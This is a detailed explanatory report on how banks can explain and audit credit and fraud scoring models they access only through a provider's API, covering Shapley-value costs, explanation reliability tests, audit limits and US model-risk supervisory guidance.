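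The documentation also suggests k-means, which summarises the data as a few typical profiles. Hwang and colleagues found that this made explanations steadier from run to run, but that they could differ sharply from those computed with the full data. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) instead recommends a reference group as large as possible, perhaps the whole training set. That advice is based on one data set and one model, and with 10,000 training rows it would cost $210,800 per decision here. A cheaper option is to draw a new reference applicant at random for each combination. This costs about as much as using one reference, and on average the estimates match those from the whole reference group, though they are noisier.

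The sampling methods described earlier also save calls. The one by Rundel and colleagues, for example, uses earlier answers to choose each new query. A bank or provider can also train a second model to predict the Shapley values, as Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) did for fraud and credit data in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*. Once trained, such a model needs only one pass per case and no further calls to the scoring model, which makes it fast enough for payment systems that must respond in milliseconds. But training it takes many calls, and the bank would have to retrain it after every change to the scoring model.

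Narrower questions take fewer queries. *CAFÉ* (2025), a method for testing whether a model has unlearned something, needed between 6,240 and 31,200 queries for 240 cases, while KernelSHAP needed about 2.5 million for the same cases. A bank can check whether a lower credit limit would have changed one applicant's score with two queries.

### Coarse output

More queries cannot recover detail that the API does not return. In the invented model shown earlier, when the API returns only decisions, utilisation and missed payments receive equal values and account history receives zero. Those values are already exact for the decision output, so more queries would not change them.

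Explanations for approved customers lose even more information. For example, a customer with missed payments and a short credit history might have an 18% probability of default, 2 percentage points below the cut-off. Every mixture of her features with the reference applicant's leads to approval, so all her attribution values are zero, and the bank cannot tell which features brought her so close to refusal.

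Banded scores cause a milder version of the same problem. If the provider rounds each probability down to a multiple of ten, utilisation and missed payments tie again at 18.3 points each, and account history gets 3.3. The output still looks like a numerical score.

For a continuous feature, the bank can recover some of the detail by repeatedly halving the search range, which takes about ten calls per feature. It might find that the applicant's utilisation has to fall from 90% to 62% before the model approves her. That is useful to her, but percentage points of utilisation and years of account history have no common scale, so the bank still can't rank the reasons.

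Coarse output also increases the number of queries needed to measure how a model treats different groups. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, tested whether models predicted high incomes for men and women at rates more than 5 percentage points apart. For one model with a true gap of 9.2 points, the audit took 2,349 queries on average with decisions only, 2,157 with scores and 708 with logits (the logarithm of the odds). For a model with a gap of 17 points, the figures were 191, 94 and 77.

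The large saving from logits should be interpreted cautiously. A bank that receives an unrounded probability p can calculate the logit as ln(p/(1−p)), so the two outputs contain the same information and the difference must come from how the test uses it. The tests on scores and logits also compared group averages rather than approval rates. When Pitsiorlas and colleagues looked only at people who actually had high incomes, richer output brought no consistent gain, and some audits that were conclusive with decisions were inconclusive with logits.

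### Customers who could not exist

The provider's training data would be the obvious source of reference applicants, but the bank usually can't get it. The bank's own past applicants are a reasonable substitute for explaining why a customer scored worse than others at the same bank. They are less useful for finding out which kinds of people the model learned from.

This matters because KernelSHAP sends mixtures of two people's features. Suppose a different model uses the length of a person's credit history and the age of her oldest card. The applicant has a two-year history and a two-year-old card, and the reference applicant has twenty years of each. A twenty-year history with a two-year-old oldest card is possible, if the earlier borrowing was all loans. A two-year history that includes a twenty-year-old card is not. Training fits a model to the cases in its data, and no real case limits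 what the model returns for the impossible one. Two models can therefore agree on every real customer and disagree there:

| Features taken from the applicant | Could this person exist? | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 4% | 4% |
| New card | Yes | 10% | 10% |
| Short history | No | 6% | 30% |
| Both | Yes | 16% | 16% |

With Model 1, the short history accounts for 4 points and the new card for 8. With Model 2, the short history accounts for 16 and the new card for −4, as if the new card had helped her. The applicant and her score are the same in both cases, and the reasons differ only because the two models give different scores to an applicant who cannot exist.

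The problem grows with the correlation between features. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) plots the points that such a calculation sends to a model with two correlated features, and some lie well outside the training data. Providers with full access have the same problem, since recent releases of TreeSHAP also fill in missing features without regard to the others by default (*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, 2026).

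Researchers disagree about whether this is a reason to abandon the method. Filling in features this way gives interventional Shapley values, the marginal option described earlier. The main alternative is conditional values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* summarises the two positions. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue that using conditional values confuses association with causation, and recommend interventional values for almost every purpose. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional values in risk management, because interventional values involve testing the model where no data exist and can be implausibly large for correlated features.

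Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. They trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set them to the average one by one. The predicted odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. The experiment was bound to favour interventional values, because in a linear model a feature's interventional value is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is how much the log odds change when that feature is set to the average. A linear model also cannot show the erratic behaviour of Model 2. Conditional values did better in a second experiment, which involved finding the genes behind a simulated drug response.

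Chen and colleagues' conclusion still seems right for a refused applicant, because she needs to know what the model responded to. The bank can reduce the damage by switching related features together, as in the six-block calculation, and by checking how many of the mixtures resemble anyone in its records. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes a more formal compromise, restricting interventional values to realistic inputs, but this method also needs data on what realistic applicants look like.

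A bank with API-only access can estimate conditional values from scores it already has. For each set of features, it fits a regression that predicts the model's score from those features alone, so it never has to query the model with invented customers. The number of regressions used to make this difficult. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, used TabPFN, a network that can make predictions for a new table without retraining. It was the most accurate method in most of their tests, and in the rest it came close to the best in a fraction of the running time. As in the hiring example, these values can still credit a feature that the model ignores.

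### Data that the provider adds

A bank can vary only the inputs it sends. Suppose that, in the invented model, the bank sends the applicant's identity, utilisation and account history, and the provider then looks up her missed payments at a credit bureau. Every altered version of her application is then scored with her real missed payments. The bank therefore gets the same values as in the earlier comparison with someone who had also missed payments, 19 points for utilisation and 7 for account history. It would tell her that utilisation was the main reason, although missed payments account for the most points when the bank can vary all three.

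If the provider allows it, the bank can also send the reference applicant's identity with the applicant's visible data, and the applicant's identity with the reference applicant's visible data. It can then treat everything the provider looks up as one feature. In this example that feature is missed payments alone, so the bank recovers the original values of 13.3, 17.3 and 5.3. If the provider looks up fifty items, the bank learns only their combined weight and has to rely on the provider's reason codes for detail about individual items. This works best with test identities set up by the provider, because looking up real people's bureau files for a test raises legal questions.

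The interface may also combine several systems. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that outsiders who can only query a system cannot study its components separately, including any filters on its inputs or outputs. For example, a fraud service might return 0.99 for any transaction from a blocklisted device, whatever its model calculates. A bank that changed the amount, country and hour of such a transaction would see no change in the score and might conclude that the model ignores all three.

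Fraud scores are also hard to test because they often depend on recent history. The £480 payment scored 0.91 partly because of the number of payments on that card in the past day. If the provider counts test queries as payments, each query adds one to that number, and by the two-thousandth the card appears to be under attack. Even if the provider ignores test queries, the cardholder may add to the number by making another payment during the run.

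The bank can check for this by resending the original payment after every twenty altered ones. If its score drifts, the differences between the altered versions' scores are also unreliable. A better solution is a replay service, in which the provider stores the features as they stood when the payment arrived and calculates every altered version from that record. The bank cannot build one itself because it doesn't hold the provider's data.

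### New versions and random scores

A provider may update its model without telling the bank, even partway through a 70-minute calculation. Suppose the bank sends the first four rows of the invented model's table to the old version and the last four to a new one that adds 3 points to every score. Each feature's Shapley value then rises by exactly 1 point. The explanation of her refusal now includes the effect of the update, but the result looks correct because the values still add up to the gap between the two end scores.

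A version number in each response would show the bank when the model has been updated, provided the supplier changes the number every time. Without one, the bank can send the same 200 randomly chosen past applications every day and compare the scores, which would cost $2 a day at the invented price of one cent per query. If an update changes the scores of 1% of applicants, there is an 87% chance that the sample includes at least one of them. An update that affects fewer applicants can easily go undetected. The bank should also compute an explanation soon after each decision, since a customer who complains six months later may be asking about a model the bank can no longer query.

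Some services return slightly different scores for the same input, because the model has a random element or the provider adds noise to protect its data. In the invented model, missed payments lead utilisation by 4 points. If each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the estimated lead has an error with the same standard deviation, and about one run in eleven would put utilisation first. If the bank sends each query nine times and averages the scores, the standard deviation falls to 1 point and a reversal becomes very unlikely, at nine times the cost. Averaging doesn't help if the provider always adds the same noise to the same input, because every repeat would return the same wrong score.

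### Copying, privacy and the contract

A contract may forbid reverse engineering, and sending thousands of slightly altered applications looks much like it. Vendors have reason to worry. A scorecard with ten features and five rows per feature has 50 entries, but an outsider can reproduce every total with 41 queries, one for a starting case and four for each feature. Anyone who understands such a model completely can also copy it. Boosted trees take many more queries, but a buyer with years of stored scores can still train a decent imitation.

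Privacy is the other concern. Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues (2026), in *XposedMIA*, showed that an explanation returned with a decision can help an outsider work out whether a person's record was in the training data. For a credit model, that could reveal that someone had once borrowed from one of the provider's clients. Explanations computed by the provider would save the bank most of the calls priced above, but they carry a greater privacy risk than scores alone. Hamdache and colleagues also note that providers often limit queries and check them for suspicious patterns. A bank that starts a KernelSHAP run without warning the provider may therefore have its access suspended. Unless the contract gives it testing rights, the bank may have to work with stored scores.

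### Are queries enough for an audit?

Casper and colleagues conclude that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit. Their first argument is that there are too many possible inputs to test, so queries can reveal a failure but cannot rule one out without further assumptions. If a bank tests 10,000 randomly chosen applicants and finds no serious errors, it can be 95% confident that such errors affect fewer than about 0.03% of applicants from the same population, but it learns nothing about kinds of people who were not in the sample.

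They also argue that black-box results can mislead. A system may pass simple tests for discrimination while relying on biased reasoning, and a developer who knows the test cases can correct the answers to those cases without fixing the flaw. They think explanations derived from queries are often unreliable and that queries help little in repairing a fault. They want auditors to have access to the model's internals and to what they call outside-the-box information, such as documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. Trade secrets could be protected by having auditors work on the developer's premises or through an interface that runs their analyses without releasing the parameters.

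Much of their evidence comes from large neural networks, where a harmful input may be one odd string of text among a vast number of possible inputs. A credit model with thirty numerical features is easier to test thoroughly, and several of the recommended techniques, such as further training to expose hidden abilities, have no clear use on boosted trees. Their points about hidden components, known test cases and missing training data apply to credit models with little adjustment.

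Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, agree that black-box access is not always sufficient, but consider it the minimum an audit needs. The same training data or method can produce many different models, so only the finished model shows how the system behaves. Testing by query also protects trade secrets and lets auditors use one procedure for many kinds of model. Cen and Alur also describe the results as guaranteed to be faithful to the system's behaviour in practice, which is true only if the provider answers auditors with the same system that serves customers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) starts from the possibility that the provider answers auditors with a different system.

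*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures how much access matters for different tasks. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers and tried to estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions. Access to the models' inner layers reduced the error by only 1 to 3 percentage points. Raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced it by 4 to 10 points, provided the auditor's own model was large enough. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs.

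The result was very different when the developer sometimes returned the model's answer to another, similar case. With decisions alone, the auditor did no better than chance at telling honest answers from substituted ones, however many queries it made. Access to raw scores helped somewhat, and access to the inner layers helped more. Even with every layer, the auditor averaged only about 0.69 across the budgets tested, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifiers were small neural networks with five inputs and artificial data, so the exact figures may not carry over to a credit model. Goyal and colleagues also did not test explanations. But their results support both sides on different questions, since a bank can measure approval rates through an API if it can make enough queries, while checking the provider's honesty requires other evidence.

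A bank already has some of that evidence because it is also a customer. It can take applications that the provider scored in live use the day before, resend them as test cases, and compare the scores. If the contract permits, it can mix test cases with ordinary traffic so that the provider cannot easily treat them differently. It also eventually learns which borrowers repaid. These checks can expose a test service that differs from the live one, but they cannot show which of the provider's own data produced a particular score.

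## How reliable are these explanations?

A bank can't look up the true reasons for a model's score, so it has to test an explanation indirectly. It can change the features that the explanation names and see whether the score moves, compare the lists that different methods produce, or repeat the calculation to see whether the explanation changes. Researchers can also test a method on artificial data in which they already know which features matter. A method can pass one of these tests and fail another.

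### Four kinds of test

**Changing the cited features** tests fidelity, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. Suppose an explanation names a set of features T. The bank replaces those features with the reference applicant's values and measures the change in the score:

$$F(T)=f(x)-f(x_{T\to r})$$

Here x is the applicant and the second term is her score after the replacement. In the invented model, her probability of default is 40%. Replacing missed payments lowers it by 26 percentage points, replacing utilisation by 22 and replacing account history by 10. Replacing a feature picked at random would lower it by 19.3 points on average, so an explanation that names missed payments does better than chance and one that names account history does worse. But the test favours some methods. For example, LIME with a very narrow width returns exactly these three drops, so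 it would always pass.

**Overlap** compares two lists of top features. Suppose one method lists missed payments, utilisation, income and account history, in that order, and another lists utilisation, missed payments, income and loan amount. Two common measures are

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{|T_a\cap T_b|}{k},\qquad \tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

Each list has k = 4 features and the two share three, so the overlap is 0.75. Kendall's τ measures only how similarly the lists order the shared features. C is the number of pairs that both lists put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Here C is 2 and D is 1, so τ is 0.33. Two random lists of four from 24 features would have an average overlap of 0.17, which is a more useful comparison than zero.

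**Stability** has two versions. For repeated runs, the bank can count how often two runs disagree. If four runs out of five put missed payments first and one puts utilisation first, four of the ten possible pairs disagree, or 40%. For similar customers, it can divide the change in the explanation by the distance between the customers:

$$S(x,x')=\frac{\sum_i|\phi_i(x)-\phi_i(x')|}{d(x,x')}$$

A second applicant might differ from the invented one only in having a long account history. Against the first reference applicant, the Shapley values then fall from 13.3, 17.3 and 5.3 to 11, 15 and 0. These changes add up to 10 points, which is no cause for concern because the score also changes by 10 points. The same change in the explanation would need investigating if the score had barely moved. Low values of S are not always good, either. If a model's scores jump at 80% utilisation, a faithful explanation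 should change there too.

Researchers also test explanations by changing the data. *Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring* (2025) resampled four credit data sets to vary the share of defaults and tracked whether the SHAP and LIME rankings changed. *A Benchmark Study on the Stability of Interpretability in Credit Scoring* (2025) perturbed real and synthetic credit data and concluded that good predictions alone do not make a model reliable.

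**Recovery of known effects** needs artificial data. The researcher decides how much each feature matters, trains a model and compares the explanation's ranking with the true one. A common score for this is rank-biased overlap (RBO), which gives most weight to the top of the list:

$$\text{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{d}p^{\ell-1}A_\ell+p^d$$

A_ℓ is the share of the top ℓ features that the two rankings have in common, d is the number of features, and p controls how quickly the weights fall. Identical rankings score 1. With three features and p = 2/3, swapping the first two lowers the score to 0.67, while swapping the last two lowers it to 0.89.

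### The same method, run again

Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP five times for each applicant, changing only the random group of 100 reference applicants. For a neural network, the most important feature varied across the five runs for 8.1% of applicants in German Credit, a small public data set, and for 67.7% in the much larger Give Me Some Credit. In Give Me Some Credit, the most important feature differed between any two runs 42.9% of the time.

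The Give Me Some Credit dataset has ten features, which allow only 1,024 combinations, and the software evaluated all of them. The main reason therefore changed between runs because of the choice of reference applicants, and sampling more combinations could not have helped. Larger reference groups reduced the share of comparisons in which two runs named different sets of top three features, from 49% with 100 reference applicants to 19% with 1,600. At the hypothetical price of one cent a call, explaining one decision with 1,600 reference applicants would cost $16,384.

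Hwang and colleagues found little instability when they measured how much the values changed instead of how much the rankings changed. If two features are worth 1.2 and 1.1 points, a tiny error is enough to reverse their order. Such a swap is sometimes harmless, because the features matter about equally. But the changes in value can also be large, even when the model is confident. It gave one German Credit applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk, yet across five runs the value for the applicant's existing credits ranged from 0.4 to 8.4 percentage points, and its rank from second to eleventh. No feature was among the top three in more than three of the runs.

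A bank can remove the variation by using the same 100 reference applicants every time. Identical applicants will then get the same reasons, but those reasons may still depend on which 100 people the bank happened to draw. K-means summaries also give steadier explanations, but for a decision tree trained on Give Me Some Credit, 89% of those explanations had a different top three from an explanation that used the full training data, compared with 6% for random groups of 100.

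Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the spread over several runs. Their example rule keeps a feature only if it ranks in the top three in at least four of five runs. Three features pass for the median German Credit applicant, but none pass for the unstable applicant above, so a bank would at least know that it had no dependable answer. Nobody has validated the rule as a safety threshold.

The problem may be worse for models with many features. On a medical data set with 278 features, the software kept only ten per explanation, its default limit. Two runs gave different top three features about 80% of the time.

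### Data with known answers

Repeated runs can show that an explanation is unstable, but a stable explanation may still be wrong. To test accuracy, Alonso and Carbó, two economists at Spain's central bank, generated artificial data sets that resemble loan applications and set the importance of each feature themselves (*Accuracy of Explanations of Machine Learning Models for Credit Decisions*, 2022; a version appeared in *Computational Economics* in November 2025). They trained boosted trees and deep neural networks to predict default, then compared the true ranking of features with the rankings from SHAP and permutation importance, using rank-biased overlap (RBO), a measure of how similar two rankings are.

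SHAP came closer to the truth than permutation importance did, particularly for boosted trees. The accuracy of both methods varied a good deal with the data and the model, so the result is a better reason to prefer SHAP than to trust any particular SHAP ranking. The features in the artificial data were also only weakly correlated. Real credit files are harder for both methods because their features are more strongly correlated.

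This kind of test can also count a model's faults as errors in the explanation. If a model fails to learn that income matters, a correct explanation will leave income out, and the test will mark it wrong. Alonso and Carbó tuned their models and checked how predictive accuracy affected the results, which reduces the problem. A bank can't do the same with a model it buys from a provider, because it would have to train that model on artificial data. But it can test its explanation software on one of its own models whose workings it knows, such as a scorecard.

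### Language models as explainers

Large language models can turn a list of features into a readable paragraph, and they can also be asked to choose the features. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested both uses in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*. They trained a logistic regression and a boosted-tree model on 39,239 LendingClub loans with 24 features, and used 500 test loans for the comparison.

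When the language models received the correct ranking and only had to reproduce it, they made one mistake in 3,000 outputs, writing the feature name "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Months" instead of two years. An error like that in a letter to a customer would misstate her record, but software can catch it by comparing the feature names with the original list.

The language models did much worse when they received only the borrower's data and the predicted probability of default and had to name the four most important features. The table shows the average overlap between their answers and the reference list, which came from SHAP for the boosted trees and from the coefficients for the logistic regression. Random choice would give an average overlap of 16.7%.

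| Language model | Boosted trees, no examples | Boosted trees, two examples | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 21.4% | 38.3% | 19.9% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23.3% | 32.1% | 6.4% | 41.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.2% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 18.2% |

Two worked examples helped, but even the best result missed about half of the reasons. When asked to rank all 24 features, Gemini never returned a complete list, and the average rank correlation (τ) for the other two models stayed below 0.4.

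Some of the scores are well below chance, which may reflect the reference list as much as the language models. For the logistic regression, Geng and colleagues multiplied each coefficient by the borrower's own value, rather than by the difference between that value and a typical borrower's. Unless they standardised the features first, a credit score of 700 could rank highly simply because 700 is a large number.

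All three language models are now old, and newer ones might guess better. But they would still be guessing, because many different credit models could give the same borrower the same score, and general knowledge about lending can't establish which features this one used. A language model that could send its own queries to the credit model could instead run the methods described earlier.

### Earlier comparisons of methods

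Research on disagreement between explanation methods grew quickly after Krishna, Han and colleagues published *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). They interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several methods for the same prediction and 21 had often seen them disagree. They then compared six methods on four data sets, including German Credit and COMPAS, a set of risk assessments of criminal defendants. Disagreement was stronger on German Credit than on COMPAS, perhaps because German Credit has 20 features and COMPAS has seven. Compared with logistic regression, a neural network produced similar or stronger disagreement.

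Four of the six methods use gradients, which a bank with API-only access normally can't obtain, so only the comparison between LIME and KernelSHAP applies directly to bought-in models. Random noise probably explains little of the disagreement Krishna and colleagues found, because they either ran the sampling methods until the results converged or used far more samples than usual. In a follow-up survey, they showed people pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, participants resolved the conflict with an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve it.

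A later comparison on German Credit, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025), found that LIME was the most stable of six methods but shared only six of its top ten features with the SHAP methods. Even KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP, which both calculate Shapley values and had the same top ten features, ranked only seven of them in the same positions. Later studies addressed questions that Krishna and colleagues had left open. Hwang and colleagues looked for disagreement within one method, and Alonso and Carbó used artificial data because comparisons on real data cannot establish which method is right.

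*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a study by the nonprofit FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford, is the most realistic test of commercial tools. The researchers used US credit bureau data from 2009 to 2017 and gave seven companies the same four models to explain: a logistic regression, a simple neural network, a boosted-tree model and a neural network with hundreds of features. They also ran open-source tools, and tested fidelity, consistency (whether tools identify the same drivers) and usability on tasks drawn from US rules about refusal notices, discrimination and model risk.

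For each set of rules, some tools found relevant information about the model's behaviour, but no tool or approach did best on every task. This is more encouraging than the results of Krishna and colleagues but compatible with them, since several explanations can each be useful for some task and still differ from one another. Because no tool did best on every task, a vendor's success at explaining refusals is weak evidence that its tool can find discrimination. JPMorgan Chase was among the funders of the research.

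### What the impossibility result rules out

Some limits would remain even if explanations were calculated perfectly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves one for methods that are both complete and linear, as SHAP is. A method is complete if the values it assigns to the features add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the reference group's average score. It is linear if, whenever a model simply adds up separate effects of each feature, the value it assigns to a feature depends only on that feature's own effect.

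The theorem has three main assumptions. The first is that the feature in question can vary continuously around the applicant's value. The second is that some of the reference group lies outside the range the bank is asking about. The third is that the model could come from a class rich enough to behave one way near the applicant and quite differently elsewhere, as moderately sized neural networks can.

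A model with one feature shows why this causes trouble. The reference applicant has 20% utilisation and the real applicant 80%.

| Utilisation | Rising model | Humped model |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (reference applicant) | 10% | 10% |
| 60% | 23% | 36% |
| 70% | 27% | 33% |
| 80% (applicant) | 30% | 30% |

The Shapley value of utilisation is 20 points in both models, because the calculation uses only the two end points. Yet cutting utilisation to 70% lowers the applicant's probability of default in the rising model and raises it in the humped one. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that, under their assumptions, for any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution value, some model in the class has both.

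Now suppose a bank wants a rule that takes the attribution and predicts whether a small cut in utilisation would help. Sensitivity is the probability that the rule answers yes when the cut would help, and specificity the probability that it answers no when it would not, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem gives

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip scores 0.5 on both, so it already reaches this limit. The attribution alone therefore cannot guarantee anything better than guessing.

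The theorem does not rule out every use of SHAP, because it concerns guarantees that must hold for every model in the class, however odd. A bank that knows its model is linear, or that scores never improve as utilisation rises, can exclude the humped model. The theorem does not cover boosted trees, which produce steps rather than sloping lines, but two step-shaped models with the same problem are easy to build. The value of 20 points is still correct as a measure of how much worse the applicant scores than the reference applicant because of utilisation.

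Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on real data, including a credit approval data set. They trained ten neural networks on each data set and tested whether attributions could predict the effect of slightly raising or lowering a feature. SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment, while LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better.

Part of SHAP's poor result probably comes from the test treating a higher SHAP value as evidence that raising the feature would raise the output, as some published uses do. In a linear model where income lowers the risk of default, an applicant with a below-average income gets a positive value for income because it makes her riskier than average, yet a higher income would reduce her risk. A careful bank would take the value to mean that moving towards the average helps, which is correct in the linear model but still fails in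 the humped one.

The paper's remedy is to query the model directly. Suppose the score can change by at most L for each unit of change in a feature, and the bank wants to detect any effect of at least ε within a range of δ. A test with n random queries raises no false alarms and has a sensitivity of

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries detect an effect with at least 92% probability. For ten features that may vary together, the same precision takes roughly 20,000 queries, or $200 at one cent each. Boosted trees have no such limit L, because their scores can jump. But checking one specific change, such as a cut in utilisation from 80% to 70%, takes only two queries for any model.

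Correlated features can also make explanations unreliable. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proved that single-feature attributions can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that group attributions can avoid this. This supports treating balance, limit and utilisation as one block, as in the six-block calculation.

### Noise, different questions and error

Disagreement between explanations can arise in three ways, and the remedy for one may be useless for another.

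| Cause | How a bank can recognise it | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Runs of one method differ, but differ less as the sample grows | More combinations or more reference applicants; keeping only reasons that recur |
| Different questions | Each method gives a steady answer, and the answers still differ | Choosing the question, then the method, before seeing the results |
| Error | The explanation conflicts with direct queries to the model | Correcting or discarding the explanation |

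Defenders of these methods often say that the methods disagree because they measure different things, and there is a good deal of truth in this. *Predicting Consumer Default* (2019) points out that permutation importance measures lost accuracy, while SHAP measures the size of contributions. A feature can shift many scores without making them more accurate, in which case the two rankings should differ.

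Counterfactual explanations can also legitimately differ from SHAP. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant whose loan is too large and whose income is too low. If the model refuses only people with both problems, she can fix either one, but if it refuses anyone with either problem, she has to fix both. SHAP gives the two features 0.5 each in both cases. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) describes two credit refusals like this, with the same SHAP values but different counterfactual explanations.

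An explanation compares a customer with a reference group, so it can also change unintentionally when that group changes. García-Céspedes, Alias-Carrascosa and Moreno (2025) warn of this after applying SHAP to a real credit risk database. If a bank takes on many new customers with low utilisation, an existing customer's explanation may change even though she and the model have not. The new explanation is correct for the new portfolio, but neither she nor a supervisor would expect it.

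However, this reply doesn't explain the disagreement that Hwang and colleagues found between runs of the same method, since every run with randomly drawn reference applicants was meant to answer the same question. It also doesn't justify incorrect answers to the question a method is designed to address. LIME fails by its own standard if its fitted line doesn't match the scores of nearby applicants. However the bank phrases the question, a SHAP calculation is also wrong if it gives a feature zero only because the software kept the top ten.

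Above all, the people who receive an explanation rarely know which question it answers. Almost all the data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed thought that values from different methods were not comparable, yet they expected the methods to agree on the top features. A customer who reads "high utilisation" on a refusal will probably think that lower utilisation would help. If the bank computed that reason to answer a different question, it should query the model to check that lower utilisation would help before sending the letter. Because different methods answer different questions, a bank could also look at several answers and then choose the question whose answer it likes best. Fixing the method and the reference group in advance prevents this.

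### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Even a perfect explanation describes only one model, and an equally accurate model may refuse the same person for different reasons. Suppose almost everyone with high utilisation also has a high card balance. One model adds 12 points to the probability of default for high utilisation and ignores the balance. A second adds 12 points for a high balance and ignores utilisation. The two predict defaults about equally well, and both refuse an applicant with high utilisation and a high balance, but the reason is utilisation in the first model and the balance in the second. This matters to the applicant because a higher credit limit would lower her utilisation but not her balance, so it would help only with the first model.

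The two models described earlier are a more extreme case, since their scores matched for every real customer and differed only for an impossible applicant.

Random choices during training are enough to change a model's explanations. Hwang and colleagues compared how much explanations changed when they retrained their models with different random seeds and when they reran SHAP on one model. Retraining generally changed the explanations more on German Credit, which has 988 applicants, while rerunning SHAP changed them more on Give Me Some Credit, which has 45,000. Small data sets probably allow a wider range of models to fit equally well. A lender with few past defaults should therefore expect the explanations to change after retraining, even if accuracy stays the same.

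Each model's reasons may be correct for that model, so more queries can't show which set is true. A refused applicant's reasons have to come from the model that scored her, and an average over several retrained models would describe none of them. The bank can find out how much the reasons depend on the particular training run. It can't retrain the model with API-only access, so it has to ask the provider to explain the same past applicants with several retrained versions. If the provider refuses, the bank can at least recompute the explanations for a fixed sample whenever a new version arrives. With the six-block method and 100 reference applicants, explaining 50 past applicants would cost $3,200 at the invented price.

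## What do US bank supervisors expect before a model is used?

Before a bank uses a model, US bank supervisors expect it to manage the risk that the model is wrong or that staff misuse it. Explanations are one kind of evidence for this, but supervisors do not require a SHAP chart or any other particular kind of explanation. Three federal agencies set these expectations: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

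On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC jointly issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. It replaced SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC had issued in 2011 and the FDIC had adopted in 2017. The consultancy CRA (2026) describes SR 11-7 as the industry's operating manual for fifteen years and as more prescriptive than its successor, though both cover development, documentation, validation, monitoring, governance and third-party models. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, the OCC also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models.

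### Which models and banks the guidance covers

The Federal Reserve and the other two agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. They exclude simple arithmetic, and rule-based software that uses no such theories. A boosted-tree credit model clearly meets this definition, but a bank's rule for declining payments that score above 0.95 does not, and neither does a provider's blocklist of devices.

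The scorecard is harder to classify because adding up its points looks like simple arithmetic, but it probably still counts as a model if the points come from a statistical analysis of past defaults. A bank with API-only access may not know how a score is produced, so it is safest to assume that the score comes from a model.

The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. It may also matter to a smaller bank if its models are numerous and complex or its business goes beyond traditional community banking. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that the old guidance did not require them to validate their models every year.

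How much work a model needs depends on its materiality, which combines exposure (how much business depends on the output) with purpose. A bank that uses a purchased credit model to decide on $6 billion of card lending has good reason to validate it thoroughly. Another bank that uses the same model for $20 million of overdrafts may decide that the model is immaterial. The second bank would then record that the model exists, monitor its performance, and watch for changes that would make it material, such as a plan to use it for credit cards. Purpose can make a model material even when the portfolio is small, because the agencies generally see more risk in models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks.

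Materiality is separate from what the agencies call inherent risk, which grows with a model's complexity and number of assumptions and also depends on the quality and limits of its data. The agencies do not list opacity as a factor, although a bank can hardly judge the assumptions of a model it cannot inspect. They also want banks to consider risks that models share. If a bank's credit and fraud models both rely on one provider's data, an error in that data could damage both.

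The agencies use "model risk" to mean adverse financial consequences, such as losses, errors in financial reports and poor decisions by the bank. Wrongly refusing an applicant may cost the bank very little, so the harm to the applicant counts for little in deciding whether a model is material. Applicants' main protection is consumer law, including the adverse action notice a US lender must send when it refuses credit.

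### What validation involves

SR 26-2 describes "effective challenge", in which experts question a model throughout its life. These experts need technical knowledge, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to get changes made. When the model comes from a vendor, they may be able to change how the bank uses the score or stop it from buying the model, but they usually can't change the model itself.

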